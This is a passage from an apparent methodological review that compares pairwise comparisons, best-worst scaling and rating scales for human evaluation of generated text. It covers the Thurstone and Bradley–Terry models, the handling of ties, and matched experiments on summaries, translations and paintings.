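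The question should state one criterion. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, raters learned which ability the item tested, heard the user's recording and two anonymous replies, chose the better reply on that ability and briefly explained their choice. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), people who work in creative writing compared story continuations on plot, creativity, development, language and characters, and then overall. A criterion can also be narrower than "better". In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, raters first read a human-written continuation and then chose which of two generated ones was closer to it in suspense or humour, so the less funny continuation could win.

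### Pairs, full rankings and best-worst sets

With more than two systems, the evaluator can still show the stories two at a time or ask for a full ranking. In *best-worst scaling*, which Louviere developed in 1991, the rater names only the best and the worst text of a set. If a rater picks A as the best of four stories and D as the worst, A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

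For four stories written for one prompt, the formats compare as follows:

| | Stories on screen | Stories shown in total | Answers | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair separately | 2 | 12 | 6 choices | 6 of 6 |
| Best-worst scaling | 4 | 4 | 2 choices | 5 of 6 |
| Full ranking | 4 | 4 | 1 ordering | 6 of 6 |

The six pairwise comparisons from ranking four stories are not independent, so the ranking is less efficient than it looks. A rater who misunderstands one story may misplace it against all three of the others.

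The rater also has to keep all four stories in mind. Thurstone, in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, called ranking one of the simplest procedures to ask of anyone, and his examples included ranking by length, weight and beauty. People can take in the lengths of several lines at a glance, but not the quality of several stories. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) had stories from ten systems and a person for each prompt, and they chose a 5-point scale because ranking so many stories would have been tedious. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) cites advice from psychology to compare no more than seven options at once.

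Best-worst scaling also becomes less efficient as the set grows. It gives the order of 7 of the 10 pairs among five texts but only 17 of the 45 among ten, which is why evaluators usually show four. A system's score is the proportion of sets in which it was best minus the proportion in which it was worst. A system that was best in 40 of 100 sets and worst in 10 scores 0.30. A system scores 0 if its texts always fall in the middle, or if they are best in half the sets and worst in the other half.

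Most of the evidence for best-worst scaling comes from very short texts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used it to order 3,207 English words and short phrases by how positive they are. The method's split-half reliability was 0.98, compared with 0.95 for a 9-point scale with the same number of judgements. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extended the method to whole tweets. Four stories of a thousand words each would not fit on one screen as four tweets do, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much mental effort the method requires.

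### Why comparing may be easier

To give a story a 3, a rater has to remember what earlier 3s were like, which isn't necessary when comparing two stories side by side. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that raters remember a scale poorly even when scoring single words and phrases. When their workers scored 180 of these twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, 37% of the second scores differed from the first, with more changes after longer intervals. They did not repeat the best-worst questions this way, so the experiment doesn't show that choices are more consistent than scores.

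In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out that attending to two texts at once can be demanding, but that the effort may lead to more thoughtful judgements. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators choose between two translations. The researchers suggest that weighing accuracy against style in a single decision strained the translators and made their choices less consistent. The translators agreed most on the shortest passages, which fits this explanation, but the researchers did not measure the strain directly.

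The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned comparison into a method of measurement in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), using samples of handwriting as an example. Each sample makes an impression of a certain excellence on the observer, and this impression varies from one occasion to the next. The observer prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at the time. If two samples are close in quality, the weaker one will sometimes win, so the share of wins indicates how far apart they are. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model,

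$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_A - w_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the qualities of the two samples, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

The method needs no physical measure of quality, so the vote shares are only "proportions of similar judgments" and not of correct ones, as Thurstone stressed in *Three Psychophysical Laws*.

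Equal vote shares need not mean equal gaps in quality either. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, B beats A in 71% of judgements and C beats B in 71%, although C's lead over B is one and a half times B's lead over A. Impressions of C vary more, so C needs a larger lead to win as often. The same could happen with an experimental story if readers' impressions of it vary widely. The simplest version of the model rules this out by assuming that $\sigma$ is the same for every pair.

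### When a comparison is worth more than a score

A comparison has two possible answers, while a score from 0 to 100 has 101. An evaluator can also rank texts from their scores but can't recover the scores from a ranking. Even so, collecting scores may sometimes be worse than collecting comparisons.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, compared numerical answers with pairwise choices in seven tasks on Mechanical Turk. They gave each task to 100 workers, randomly assigning each worker either to give a number for each item or to choose between pairs of the same items. They then converted the numbers into choices by treating whichever of two consecutive items had the higher number as the worker's choice, and counted a tie as half an error.

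| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
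| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those tasks the figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Direct choices were more accurate or more consistent in every task. Evidently people do not compare two things by first giving each a number. But the largest gain came from distances between cities, where workers had to give a number few people know. The difference was only two percentage points for judging taglines, the closest of the seven tasks to judging open-ended writing. The workers who compared also finished faster, though this may be partly because they saw two items at a time and so had fewer answers to give. With long stories, most of the time is spent reading, and reading two stories yields one comparison but two scores.

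Each comparison carries less information than a score, so lower noise alone doesn't make comparison more accurate. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off for $n$ judgements spread over $d$ items. The average squared error of the estimated qualities is $d\sigma_c^2/n$ for scores, where $\sigma_c$ is the noise in one score. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, with noise $\sigma_o$, it is $d\sigma_o^2/n$ multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Comparison is therefore more accurate if $\sigma_o$ is low enough relative to $\sigma_c$, and the threshold does not depend on $n$ or $d$. The theorem doesn't determine the threshold, because its upper bound on the factor is at least 400,000 times its lower bound.

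Suppose two systems are closely matched, and a rater's impressions of the difference between two stories are normally distributed around the systems' true gap with standard deviation $s$. The evaluator can average the differences between scores or count only votes for the better story. If $s$ is the same either way, the votes keep $2/\pi$ of the information, or about 64%, so 157 votes are worth about 100 score differences. Votes become the better choice when seeing the stories side by side reduces $s$ by more than about a fifth, or by less if comparing is also cheaper.

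Shah and colleagues recommend estimating the noise of both formats in a small trial with known answers before choosing one. They checked the prediction on three of their tasks by estimating the true values from five randomly chosen workers per format, repeating this 100 times. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats were about equally noisy, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, a difference much smaller than the variation between draws of workers. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

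Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, argue the opposite. Fageot and colleagues know of no other work that favours ratings, and find that most published results favour comparison. Wang and Shah prove that even if raters distort the scale arbitrarily, a suitable method that uses their scores beats every method that uses only the order. The proof assumes that a rater's scores put the texts in the same order as the rater's ranking would. The Mechanical Turk experiment casts doubt on this assumption, because choices derived from scores contained more errors than direct choices. Experiments are needed to determine how the two formats perform on generated text.

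### Turning votes into scores

The simplest summary of the votes is the *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that a system wins. Win rates are comparable only if all systems face equally strong opponents. The *Bradley–Terry model*, published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, allows for differences between opponents. It gives each system $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ such that

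$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%, giving odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model these odds multiply, so A's odds against C are 7/3 × 3/2, or 3.5 to 1, and A should beat C about 78% of the time. Strengths of 3.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C reproduce all three figures. Thurstone's model also predicts 78%, and the two models' predictions rarely differ by much in practice.

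Suppose A beats C only 55% of the time. With 20 comparisons per pair, a gap this large could easily be due to chance. With 100 per pair, chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, and the evaluator should conclude that a single strength per system does not describe these votes. Perhaps A beats B on plot, while raters who compare A with C mostly notice C's jokes. Using different raters or prompts for different pairs could have the same effect. If the evaluator fits the model anyway, with equal numbers of votes for each pair, the model predicts that A beats B 62% of the time, A beats C 63% and B beats C 52%. Each prediction is about 8 percentage points away from the observed rates of 70%, 55% and 60%, so the evaluator should publish the win rate for each pair alongside the strengths.

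Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual Elo scale, A's 70% record against B corresponds to a lead of 147 points. Elo ratings change after every vote, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that newer votes therefore weigh more than older ones. That weighting makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but not for a fixed set of stories. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds a Bradley–Terry ranking to its Elo ratings for this reason.

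### How many pairs, and what votes leave out

With $n$ systems there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 45 for ten systems. The evaluator can skip some of them because the model can estimate the missing results. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* analyses which pairs to choose for a fixed total number of judgements. Comparing nine systems with one common baseline takes only nine pairs, yet as the number of systems grows, the squared error increases at the same rate as when raters compare every pair. A chain, in which A is compared with B, B with C and so on, is much worse because errors build up along it. Two groups of systems linked by a single pair have the same problem.

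These results depend on the model being right. In the example above, inferring A's record against C from each system's record against B would have given 78% instead of 55%. The baseline should also be reasonably close to the other systems in quality. If they all beat it almost every time, the votes give little evidence of which is best.

Bradley–Terry strengths are relative, so doubling them all leaves every prediction unchanged. Strengths from two studies can be compared only if the studies share some systems. Including human-written stories as one of the systems gives readers a familiar reference point, though not an absolute one.

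Votes can also form a cycle. Suppose three raters rank three systems, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model gives all three systems the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair, even though each pair has a winner.

A more serious problem for anyone choosing a system is that a vote doesn't record the size of a win. Suppose A's stories are slightly better than B's on 60 of 100 prompts, slightly worse on 30 and disastrous on 10. A's win rate is 60%. But suppose a slight difference is half a point on a 1-to-5 scale and a disaster is four points. A then gains 30 points from its wins and loses 15 from narrow defeats and 40 from disasters, so its stories average a quarter of a point lower than B's. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make the same objection to pairwise evaluation.

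Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, showed that pairwise comparisons can hide rare but severe failures. They made a damaged copy of each of six systems by adding long random strings to 5% of its texts. The damage raised the leading system's average distance from the correct answers from 162 to 273 character edits, but the damaged copy still came second of 12 in the Bradley–Terry ranking, behind only the original. An automatic measure of similarity to the correct answer decided these comparisons, but human votes would also count each damaged text as just one loss.

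Graded answers recover some of this information. In the study by Song and colleagues, translators could call one translation "better" or "much better", and a much worse translation lost two points instead of one. But raters may disagree about how large a difference counts as "much better", and rating scales have a similar problem. A separate yes-or-no question about whether each text is usable would identify very bad texts more directly.

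### Whether to allow ties

Raters who must choose between two equally good stories will answer arbitrarily. These answers favour neither system if the side each story appears on is randomised, but they add noise and lower the measured agreement between raters. Suppose system A wins 60 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 20. Analysts commonly count a tie as half a win for each system, which gives A a win rate of 70%. If raters had to choose and tossed a coin for the 20 tied pairs, the expected win rate would be the same, but the actual rate would vary from one study to the next. A tie option is therefore better for stories that raters can't tell apart.

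The case for forced choice is that raters often call a tie when they could tell the texts apart, either because they underestimate their own judgment or because they would rather not make the effort. If raters forced to choose would have preferred A in 12 of the 20 tied pairs, the tie option conceals a small but real advantage. Song and colleagues found that translators used the option freely when comparing two translations directly, calling 16% to 19% of pairs about the same. When translators marked errors in each translation separately, only about 7% of pairs received equal scores. Song and colleagues suspect that some of the differences found by marking errors were spurious. But ties may also have obscured a real difference between two English–German systems. Translators called 37% of those pairs ties, and the direct comparison ranked the systems in the opposite order from the two error-marking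 methods, although its result was not statistically significant.

A tie may also depend more on the prompt than on the systems. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can compare two anonymous chatbots. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the prompts a language model judged easiest and 35% more likely on those it judged most objective, but hardly more likely between chatbots with similar ratings. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by a relative 0.5% to 3%. The most subjective prompts produced somewhat fewer ties, so the problem may be smaller for stories than for factual questions. Visitors to a public website may also use the tie button differently from paid raters.

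Levtsov and Ustalov found that Bradley–Terry rankings needed many more comparisons to become stable when ties were frequent. In one of their tests, on programs that detect toxic comments, 88% of comparisons were ties. In a simulation based on generated text, they replaced results with ties at random, and the ranking still correlated at 0.8 with the ranking by average score when half the results were tied. In all these experiments, automatic measures decided which system won. Human raters do not distribute ties at random, and if ties are concentrated among the closest systems, they will slow down the comparisons that need the most votes.

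*Steering Readerly Dynamics* avoids choosing between the two approaches by requiring raters to pick one of two continuations and then rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Each rater interprets the confidence scale in their own way, but this does not affect the vote. An evaluator can count low-confidence votes as half-wins and check whether the same system still wins.

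## Experiments that used both formats on the same material

A fair test of the two formats changes only the format. The same or similar people judge the same texts on the same criterion, and do about the same amount of work in each format. The researcher must also measure agreement on a common basis, for instance by converting each rater's scores into wins, losses and ties. Researchers have run several tests of the two formats since 2010, but each fails to meet at least one of these conditions, most often the equal amount of work.

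### Larger gains for clarity than for fluency

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments. In each pair, some raters scored single texts, while others saw two texts and moved a slider towards the one they preferred, moving it further if the preference was stronger. Raters with no preference left the slider in the middle and ticked a box. The texts came from programs built for narrow tasks: choosing names and pronouns for the people in Wikipedia introductions, writing wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, and describing one picture out of seven so that a reader could find it. Raters judged how clear each text was and how well it read.

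Agreement on clarity rose in all three pairs. Kendall's W went from 0.543 to 0.717 for the Wikipedia texts, from 0.497 to 0.626 for the forecasts, and from 0.471 to 0.573 for the picture descriptions. Agreement on fluency fell slightly for the Wikipedia texts (0.760 to 0.725) and the picture descriptions (0.676 to 0.654), and barely rose for the forecasts (0.533 to 0.542).

Belz and Kow conclude that raters find clarity hard to judge on a scale. In the Wikipedia scores, 27 of the 45 pairs of systems differed significantly in fluency but only 19 in clarity. An evaluator with only those scores would have concluded that the systems were more alike in clarity than in fluency. In the comparisons, about as many pairs differed significantly in clarity (26) as in fluency (24). Raters also repeated their own judgements of clarity more consistently when comparing, with an average W of 0.69 against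 0.53 when scoring, while their consistency on fluency was about 0.71 in both formats.

However, raters who compared Wikipedia texts had two aids that raters who scored single texts did not. One of the two texts was always the human-written original, which served as a model answer, and orange highlighting showed where the texts referred to people differently. In the forecast experiments, university staff gave the scores and linguistics students made the comparisons, so the raters differed as well as the format.

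Raters also made more comparisons than they gave scores, with 1,210 against 484 for the forecasts and 3,136 against 896 for the descriptions. This helps to explain why comparison found more significant differences. For the fluency of the descriptions, for example, it found 22 out of 28 where scoring found 15, although agreement hardly changed. The extra data may also have raised W, because each forecast rater saw each system in ten comparisons but scored only two of its texts, and an order of 11 systems is steadier when it is based on ten judgements of each system instead of two. The Wikipedia pair had 300 trials in each format, so it doesn't have this problem, and it shows the largest gain in clarity.

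The fall in fluency for the descriptions may not be real. Eight raters gave the scores and 28 made the comparisons, and W is higher by chance when there are fewer raters. For $m$ raters who each order all the systems without ties, the average correlation between two raters' orders is

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

Agreement on fluency was about the same for scoring (0.63) and comparing (0.64). For the clarity of the descriptions, the average correlation was higher with comparing (0.56) than with scoring (0.40).

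Belz and Kow also used analysis of variance, in which the F ratio compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. When people scored the clarity of single descriptions, F was 6.4 for systems and 13.1 for raters. The raters scored on an unmarked slider, and their habits in using it affected the scores more than which system had written the description. With comparisons, F was 46.5 for systems and 1.3 for raters. Most of the drop in F for raters comes from the format, because a rater's strictness cancels out when two texts are compared. Much of the rise in F for systems could come from the extra data. F grows roughly in proportion to the number of scores, and the comparison experiment had seven times as many, since every comparison gives a score to two systems.

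### When most of the texts are alike

The summary study by Steen and Markert came closer to equal conditions. It used 60 crowdworkers and the same 500 summaries for each combination of format and criterion. Raters either scored summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked the five summaries of an article from best to worst without ties. For coherence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 with ranking and 0.22 with scores. For repetition, alpha was higher with scores, at 0.27 compared with 0.18 for ranking.

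Most of the summaries contained no repetition, and most of the scores for it were 7. Suppose an article has four summaries without repetition and one that repeats a sentence. Two raters may both give four 7s and a 3, agreeing completely. If they have to rank the summaries instead, both put the repetitive one last but must order the other four arbitrarily. They will then agree on about seven of the ten pairs, or only about five if none of the summaries repeats anything. Steen and Markert suspect that this happened, and raters told them that the summaries were hard to rank because most avoided repetition well.

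The two alphas also measure slightly different things. A rater who ranks five summaries uses each rank once per article, so the ranks don't show how strict the rater is or whether one article's summaries are better overall than another's. With scores, alpha falls when raters differ in strictness and rises when they agree that one article's summaries are all worse than another's. Some of ranking's lead on coherence might therefore come from removing differences in strictness, rather than from raters seeing the differences between summaries more clearly.

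Ranking and Likert scoring would have led to much the same conclusions about the systems. Both put the five sources in the same order for repetition. For coherence, they differed only in the order of the human-written summaries and one program, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant in either format. Split-half reliability for coherence was 0.98 with ranking and 0.96 with Likert scores. For repetition, it was 0.91 with ranking and 0.95 with Likert scores.

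Steen and Markert also measured how much working time raters needed with each format to approach the results of the full study. For coherence, ranking took less time. For repetition, ranking was less efficient in small samples but matched Likert scoring in larger ones, because raters spent less time on ranking overall.

*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design for factual consistency, which workers can judge only by reading the article. Crowdworkers either scored four systems' summaries from 1 to 5 or named the most and least consistent of the four. The study used 100 articles from each of two news collections, with three workers per article.

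In the CNN/DailyMail collection, many summaries scored 4 or 5, and the systems' averages ranged only from 3.86 to 4.02. Best-worst choices were more reliable than scores, with an alpha of 0.16 against 0.04 and a split-half reliability of 0.88 against 0.46. Summaries in the XSum collection are one sentence long and more prone to factual errors, and the systems' averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43. The two formats differed less on this collection, with an alpha of 0.25 for best-worst choices against 0.22 for scores and a split-half reliability of 0.90 against 0.93. The difference in split-half reliability on XSum means little, because a correlation between only four pairs of averages is unstable.

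Comparison thus did better than scoring on similar summaries here but worse in the repetition study, perhaps because the summaries were similar in different ways. If neither of two summaries repeats anything, raters have no difference in repetition to find. Tang and colleagues' explanation for their result is that two summaries that both score 5 for factual consistency may still differ in small ways, which raters notice only when they have to pick one. Best-worst scaling also forces fewer arbitrary choices than a full ranking, because it leaves the middle two of the four summaries unordered.

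An evaluator of stories can run a small trial to test which case applies. Raters score some stories one at a time and later compare the pairs they scored equally. If different raters tend to prefer the same story in these pairs, comparison reveals differences that the scale missed. If their choices look random, forcing a choice only adds noise.

The study's raw disagreement rates favour best-worst scaling less than they seem to. At least one of the three workers disagreed with the others about a summary's category (best, worst or neither) in 75% of cases for CNN/DailyMail and 70% for XSum, compared with 88% and 92% for its score. But workers are more likely to agree by chance when there are three categories instead of five scores. Guessing would produce a disagreement about 84% of the time with best-worst scaling, and 96% of the time if workers guessed evenly among the five scores. The raw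 rates also suggest that scores were less reliable for XSum than for CNN/DailyMail, while alpha and split-half reliability show the opposite.

Tang and colleagues had 43 workers repeat their judgements a week later, without warning. Scores on the 5-point scale moved by an average of 0.92 points, more than the gap between the best and worst systems in either collection. Single scores were therefore noisy, but this result doesn't show whether best-worst choices would have been more stable.

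Small changes to the formats mattered about as much as the choice between them. A 10-point scale raised alpha to 0.13 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.30 for XSum, so on XSum it did better than ordinary best-worst scaling. When workers using best-worst scaling also rated the difference between the best and worst summaries on a 3-point scale, alpha reached 0.29 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.31 for XSum. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that the range of the scale made little difference. Tang and colleagues let each worker complete at most two blocks of 20 summaries across all the tasks, so mostly different people used each version, which may explain some of the differences.

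### Side-by-side display without a vote

In a pairwise comparison, raters see the texts together, and they choose between them instead of grading each. Song and colleagues tested these two changes separately with professional translators. The translators marked and graded errors in one translation at a time, did the same with two translations side by side, or chose between two translations using options such as "much better" and "about the same". The same three translators judged each text in all three ways. The researchers converted every result into a win, loss or tie before computing alpha, so the values are directly comparable.

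| | Errors marked in one text at a time | Choice between two texts | Errors marked in two texts side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.218 | 0.238 | 0.251 |
| English–German | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.359 |

A plain choice between two texts barely improved on marking errors in single texts. Marking errors side by side helped more, especially for English–German. Both side-by-side methods did better than single-text marking on the two leading systems in each language pair, where evaluators most need to detect small differences. For these systems, alpha was about 0.05 higher for a plain choice than for single-text marking (0.206 against 0.156, and 0.160 against 0.115).

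Side-by-side marking probably helped because the translators treated shared errors more consistently. A rater who notices an error in one text but misses it in the other creates a score difference unrelated to quality. When a translator marked an error in wording shared by two Chinese–English translations, they marked the same words in both 27% of the time when working on one text at a time and 68% of the time when working side by side. For English–German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%.

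Consistency also rose for translations that never appeared on the same screen, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German, about half of the gain for translations shown together. Song and colleagues think the side-by-side work sharpened the translators' standards, but the translators did the single-text marking in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so another year of experience could have had the same effect. The researchers also excluded passages judged by one translator who had marked far more errors than the others, which reduced the Chinese–English sample from 377 passages to 220.

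Text length may matter more for stories than any of this. In the shortest third of the English–German passages, which averaged 11 words, alpha was 0.314 for a plain choice and 0.193 for single-text marking. In the longest third, which averaged 129 words, alpha was 0.165 for the plain choice and 0.231 for single-text marking. The longest Chinese–English passages averaged only 53 words, and the two methods were about equal on them. Each English–German group had only about 35 passages, so the reversal is uncertain, but it is a reason to doubt that results from single paragraphs apply to thousand-word stories.

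Choosing between translations without marking errors took about 60% less time per translation than marking errors in one translation at a time, while marking errors in translations shown side by side took about 20% more. Much of the 60% reduction must come from skipping the error marking, so it is weak evidence on whether choosing is faster than giving a quick score.

In their main experiment, Zouhar and colleagues varied only the number of translations shown per screen, from one to four. Professional translators judged ten English–Japanese translations of each document, nine by machines and one by a person. In every condition, the translators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Each translator worked in all four conditions, with different documents in each.

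| Translations per screen | Average gap between two raters | Average gap when a rater repeated a judgement | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 78 s |
| 2 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 55 s |
| 3 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 54 s |
| 4 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 59 s |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one and gave the smallest gap between raters. The time saving is clear, but the gain in agreement may be partly an artefact, because the range of the systems' average scores also shrank, from 22.4 points with one translation per screen to 18.7 with three. Relative to the differences between systems, raters therefore disagreed about as much with three as with one. The systems' order was also hardly more stable when the researchers used only part of the data (0.802 and 0.813). With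 two per screen, the format closest to a pairwise comparison, raters were less consistent than with one when they scored the same translations again.

Seeing several texts together can also change the score each one gets. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the same screen, a small drop compared with the differences between most of the systems. The number of translations on screen had a larger effect on the rank of the human translation, which came fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four.

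*RankME* (2018) describes an earlier method that also combined relative judgements with a continuous scale, and reports that it made ratings significantly more reliable and consistent than traditional methods did. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes the method's use in a contest with 20 systems and a baseline. Crowdworkers saw five systems' outputs for the same input and ranked them, with ties allowed. They judged quality and naturalness in separate tasks, so that their opinion of one would have less effect on their rating of the other.

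### The same experts, judging both ways

In most of these experiments, different people used each format. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts use both, but to judge paintings rather than texts. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting formed three panels of five, and each panel judged 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and artistic conception. The experts scored every painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

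Kendall's W averaged 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, which may be the closest match to judging stories. Preferences also better matched a rough division of the paintings into good, medium and poor. For sets of one painting from each group, preferences gave the right order 92% of the time and ratings 86%. Because the division came from discussions among experts, this is limited evidence of validity as well as reliability.

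W gives preferences an advantage here because they supplied far more data. For each quality, an expert gave a painting one score but compared it with about 24 others. The ratings took roughly 7 hours of expert time in total, and the comparisons took 108. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs and measured agreement pair by pair. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for preferences and 0.306 for ratings, and it was higher for preferences in 12 of the 15 combinations of panel and quality. This is the better estimate of the advantage per judgement, though a 5-point scale also creates many ties between paintings when an expert might still have preferred one.

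The order of the tasks may also have favored the comparisons. Every expert rated the paintings first and so already knew them when the comparisons began. Zhao and colleagues chose this order to keep the comparisons from influencing the ratings, but having half of the experts start with the comparisons would have shown how much familiarity mattered.

The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they could look at reference paintings for each level throughout. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another.

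Comparisons were not clearly a better use of the experts' time than ratings. The order based on one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the order from the full panel's comparisons. For ratings, the correlation with the full panel's order was 0.79 with one expert and 0.91 with three. At the average pace, three experts needed about an hour and a half for their ratings, while one expert needed about seven hours for the comparisons. The three-expert correlation is somewhat inflated because those experts make up more than half of the full panel. Even so, an evaluator with a fixed budget may gain more by adding raters than by switching to comparisons. The balance could differ for long stories, where reading takes most of the time.

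### Why the translation contests stopped ranking

The yearly machine translation contest WMT has used both formats on a large scale. In 2006 its raters scored fluency and adequacy on 5-point scales. A 2007 study found that raters took longer and agreed less when scoring translations this way than when ranking them, and the contest switched to ranking five translations at a time.

In 2016 the organisers tried *direct assessment*, in which a rater gives one translation a score from 0 to 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount that the resulting order of the systems correlated strongly with the order from ranking, and that the scores also measured each system's absolute quality. The contest adopted direct assessment as its standard in 2017. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky partly attribute the wider decline of comparison to the cost of judging so many pairs. They add that the assumptions of models such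 as Bradley–Terry are explicit, which made comparison easier to criticise than averaging.

There is no sign in this history that raters came to agree more on scores than on rankings. Direct assessment had its own problems. Song and colleagues note that it is reliable when each translation receives 15 or more scores, and that as systems improved it wrongly placed high-quality human translations below machine ones. In 2021 the contest introduced error marking by experts who could see the surrounding text. Longer passages also make it harder to return to ranking. Zouhar and colleagues point out that showing every system's output at once is difficult when raters judge whole documents, so their method shows a few at a time and keeps the absolute scale.

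### Forced choices, ties and the lack of stories

Only two of the matched experiments on generated text barred ties. Steen and Markert required a full ranking of five summaries, and Tang and colleagues required a best and a worst of four. Belz and Kow let raters say how strongly they preferred a text or that they had no preference, as did Song and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues allowed ties. None of these experiments tested a strict forced choice between two texts, the format that many evaluators of stories use. The Mechanical Turk experiments of Shah and colleagues come closest, but comparison helped little with product taglines, their task most similar to judging stories.

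Few of these experiments used stories. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's experiment with GPT-3 did, but its raters compared whole systems, not individual stories. In *Frankentext* (2025), which tests a method of building long stories from random fragments of text, three raters evaluated 30 stories one at a time and three compared 20 pairs. The questions and samples differed, so we can't tell from the agreement figures which format was more reliable.

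The comparison format has the higher value in 11 of the 14 matched results below, though several differences are very small. Values can be compared only if they are for the same measure on the same material.

| Experiment | Material and criterion | Measure | Scoring or marking single texts or pictures | Comparing or ranking | Ties or degrees in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belz and Kow | Wikipedia texts: clarity; fluency | W | 0.543; 0.760 | 0.717; 0.725 | Both |
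| Belz and Kow | Weather forecasts: clarity; fluency | W | 0.497; 0.533 | 0.626; 0.542 | Both |
| Belz and Kow | Picture descriptions: clarity; fluency | W | 0.471; 0.676 | 0.573; 0.654 | Both |
| Steen and Markert | Summaries: coherence; repetition | Alpha | 0.22; 0.27 | 0.43; 0.18 | Neither |
| Tang and colleagues | Factual consistency: CNN/DailyMail; XSum | Alpha | 0.04; 0.22 | 0.16; 0.25 | Neither |
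| Song and colleagues | Translations: Chinese–English; English–German | Alpha | 0.218; 0.235 | 0.238; 0.240 | Both |
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings: order of all 50 | W | 0.697 | 0.795 | Ties |
| Zhao and colleagues | Paintings: pair by pair | Kappa | 0.306 | 0.373 | Ties |

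## When ratings and rankings disagree, and how to combine them

Comparisons produced higher agreement than scores in most of the matched experiments. This is enough reason to prefer comparisons only if both formats measure the same quality with different amounts of noise. Raters may attend to different things when they score and when they compare, and the format with higher agreement could then still favour the wrong system.

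### The same answers, scored and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on answers by Alpaca-7B, a small chat model of that year, to a wide range of instructions. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw two answers to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. (Zhao and colleagues cite the study as one in which the same people did both, which is a mistake.) The researchers combined three workers' judgements of each item, counted the answer with the higher score as preferred, and set the two verdicts side by side for 500 pairs:

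| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first is better | Comparison: second is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and rankings produced the same verdict on only 40.6% of pairs. They produced opposite winners on 14.2%, and on the remaining 45% one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, it was the same about two-thirds of the time.

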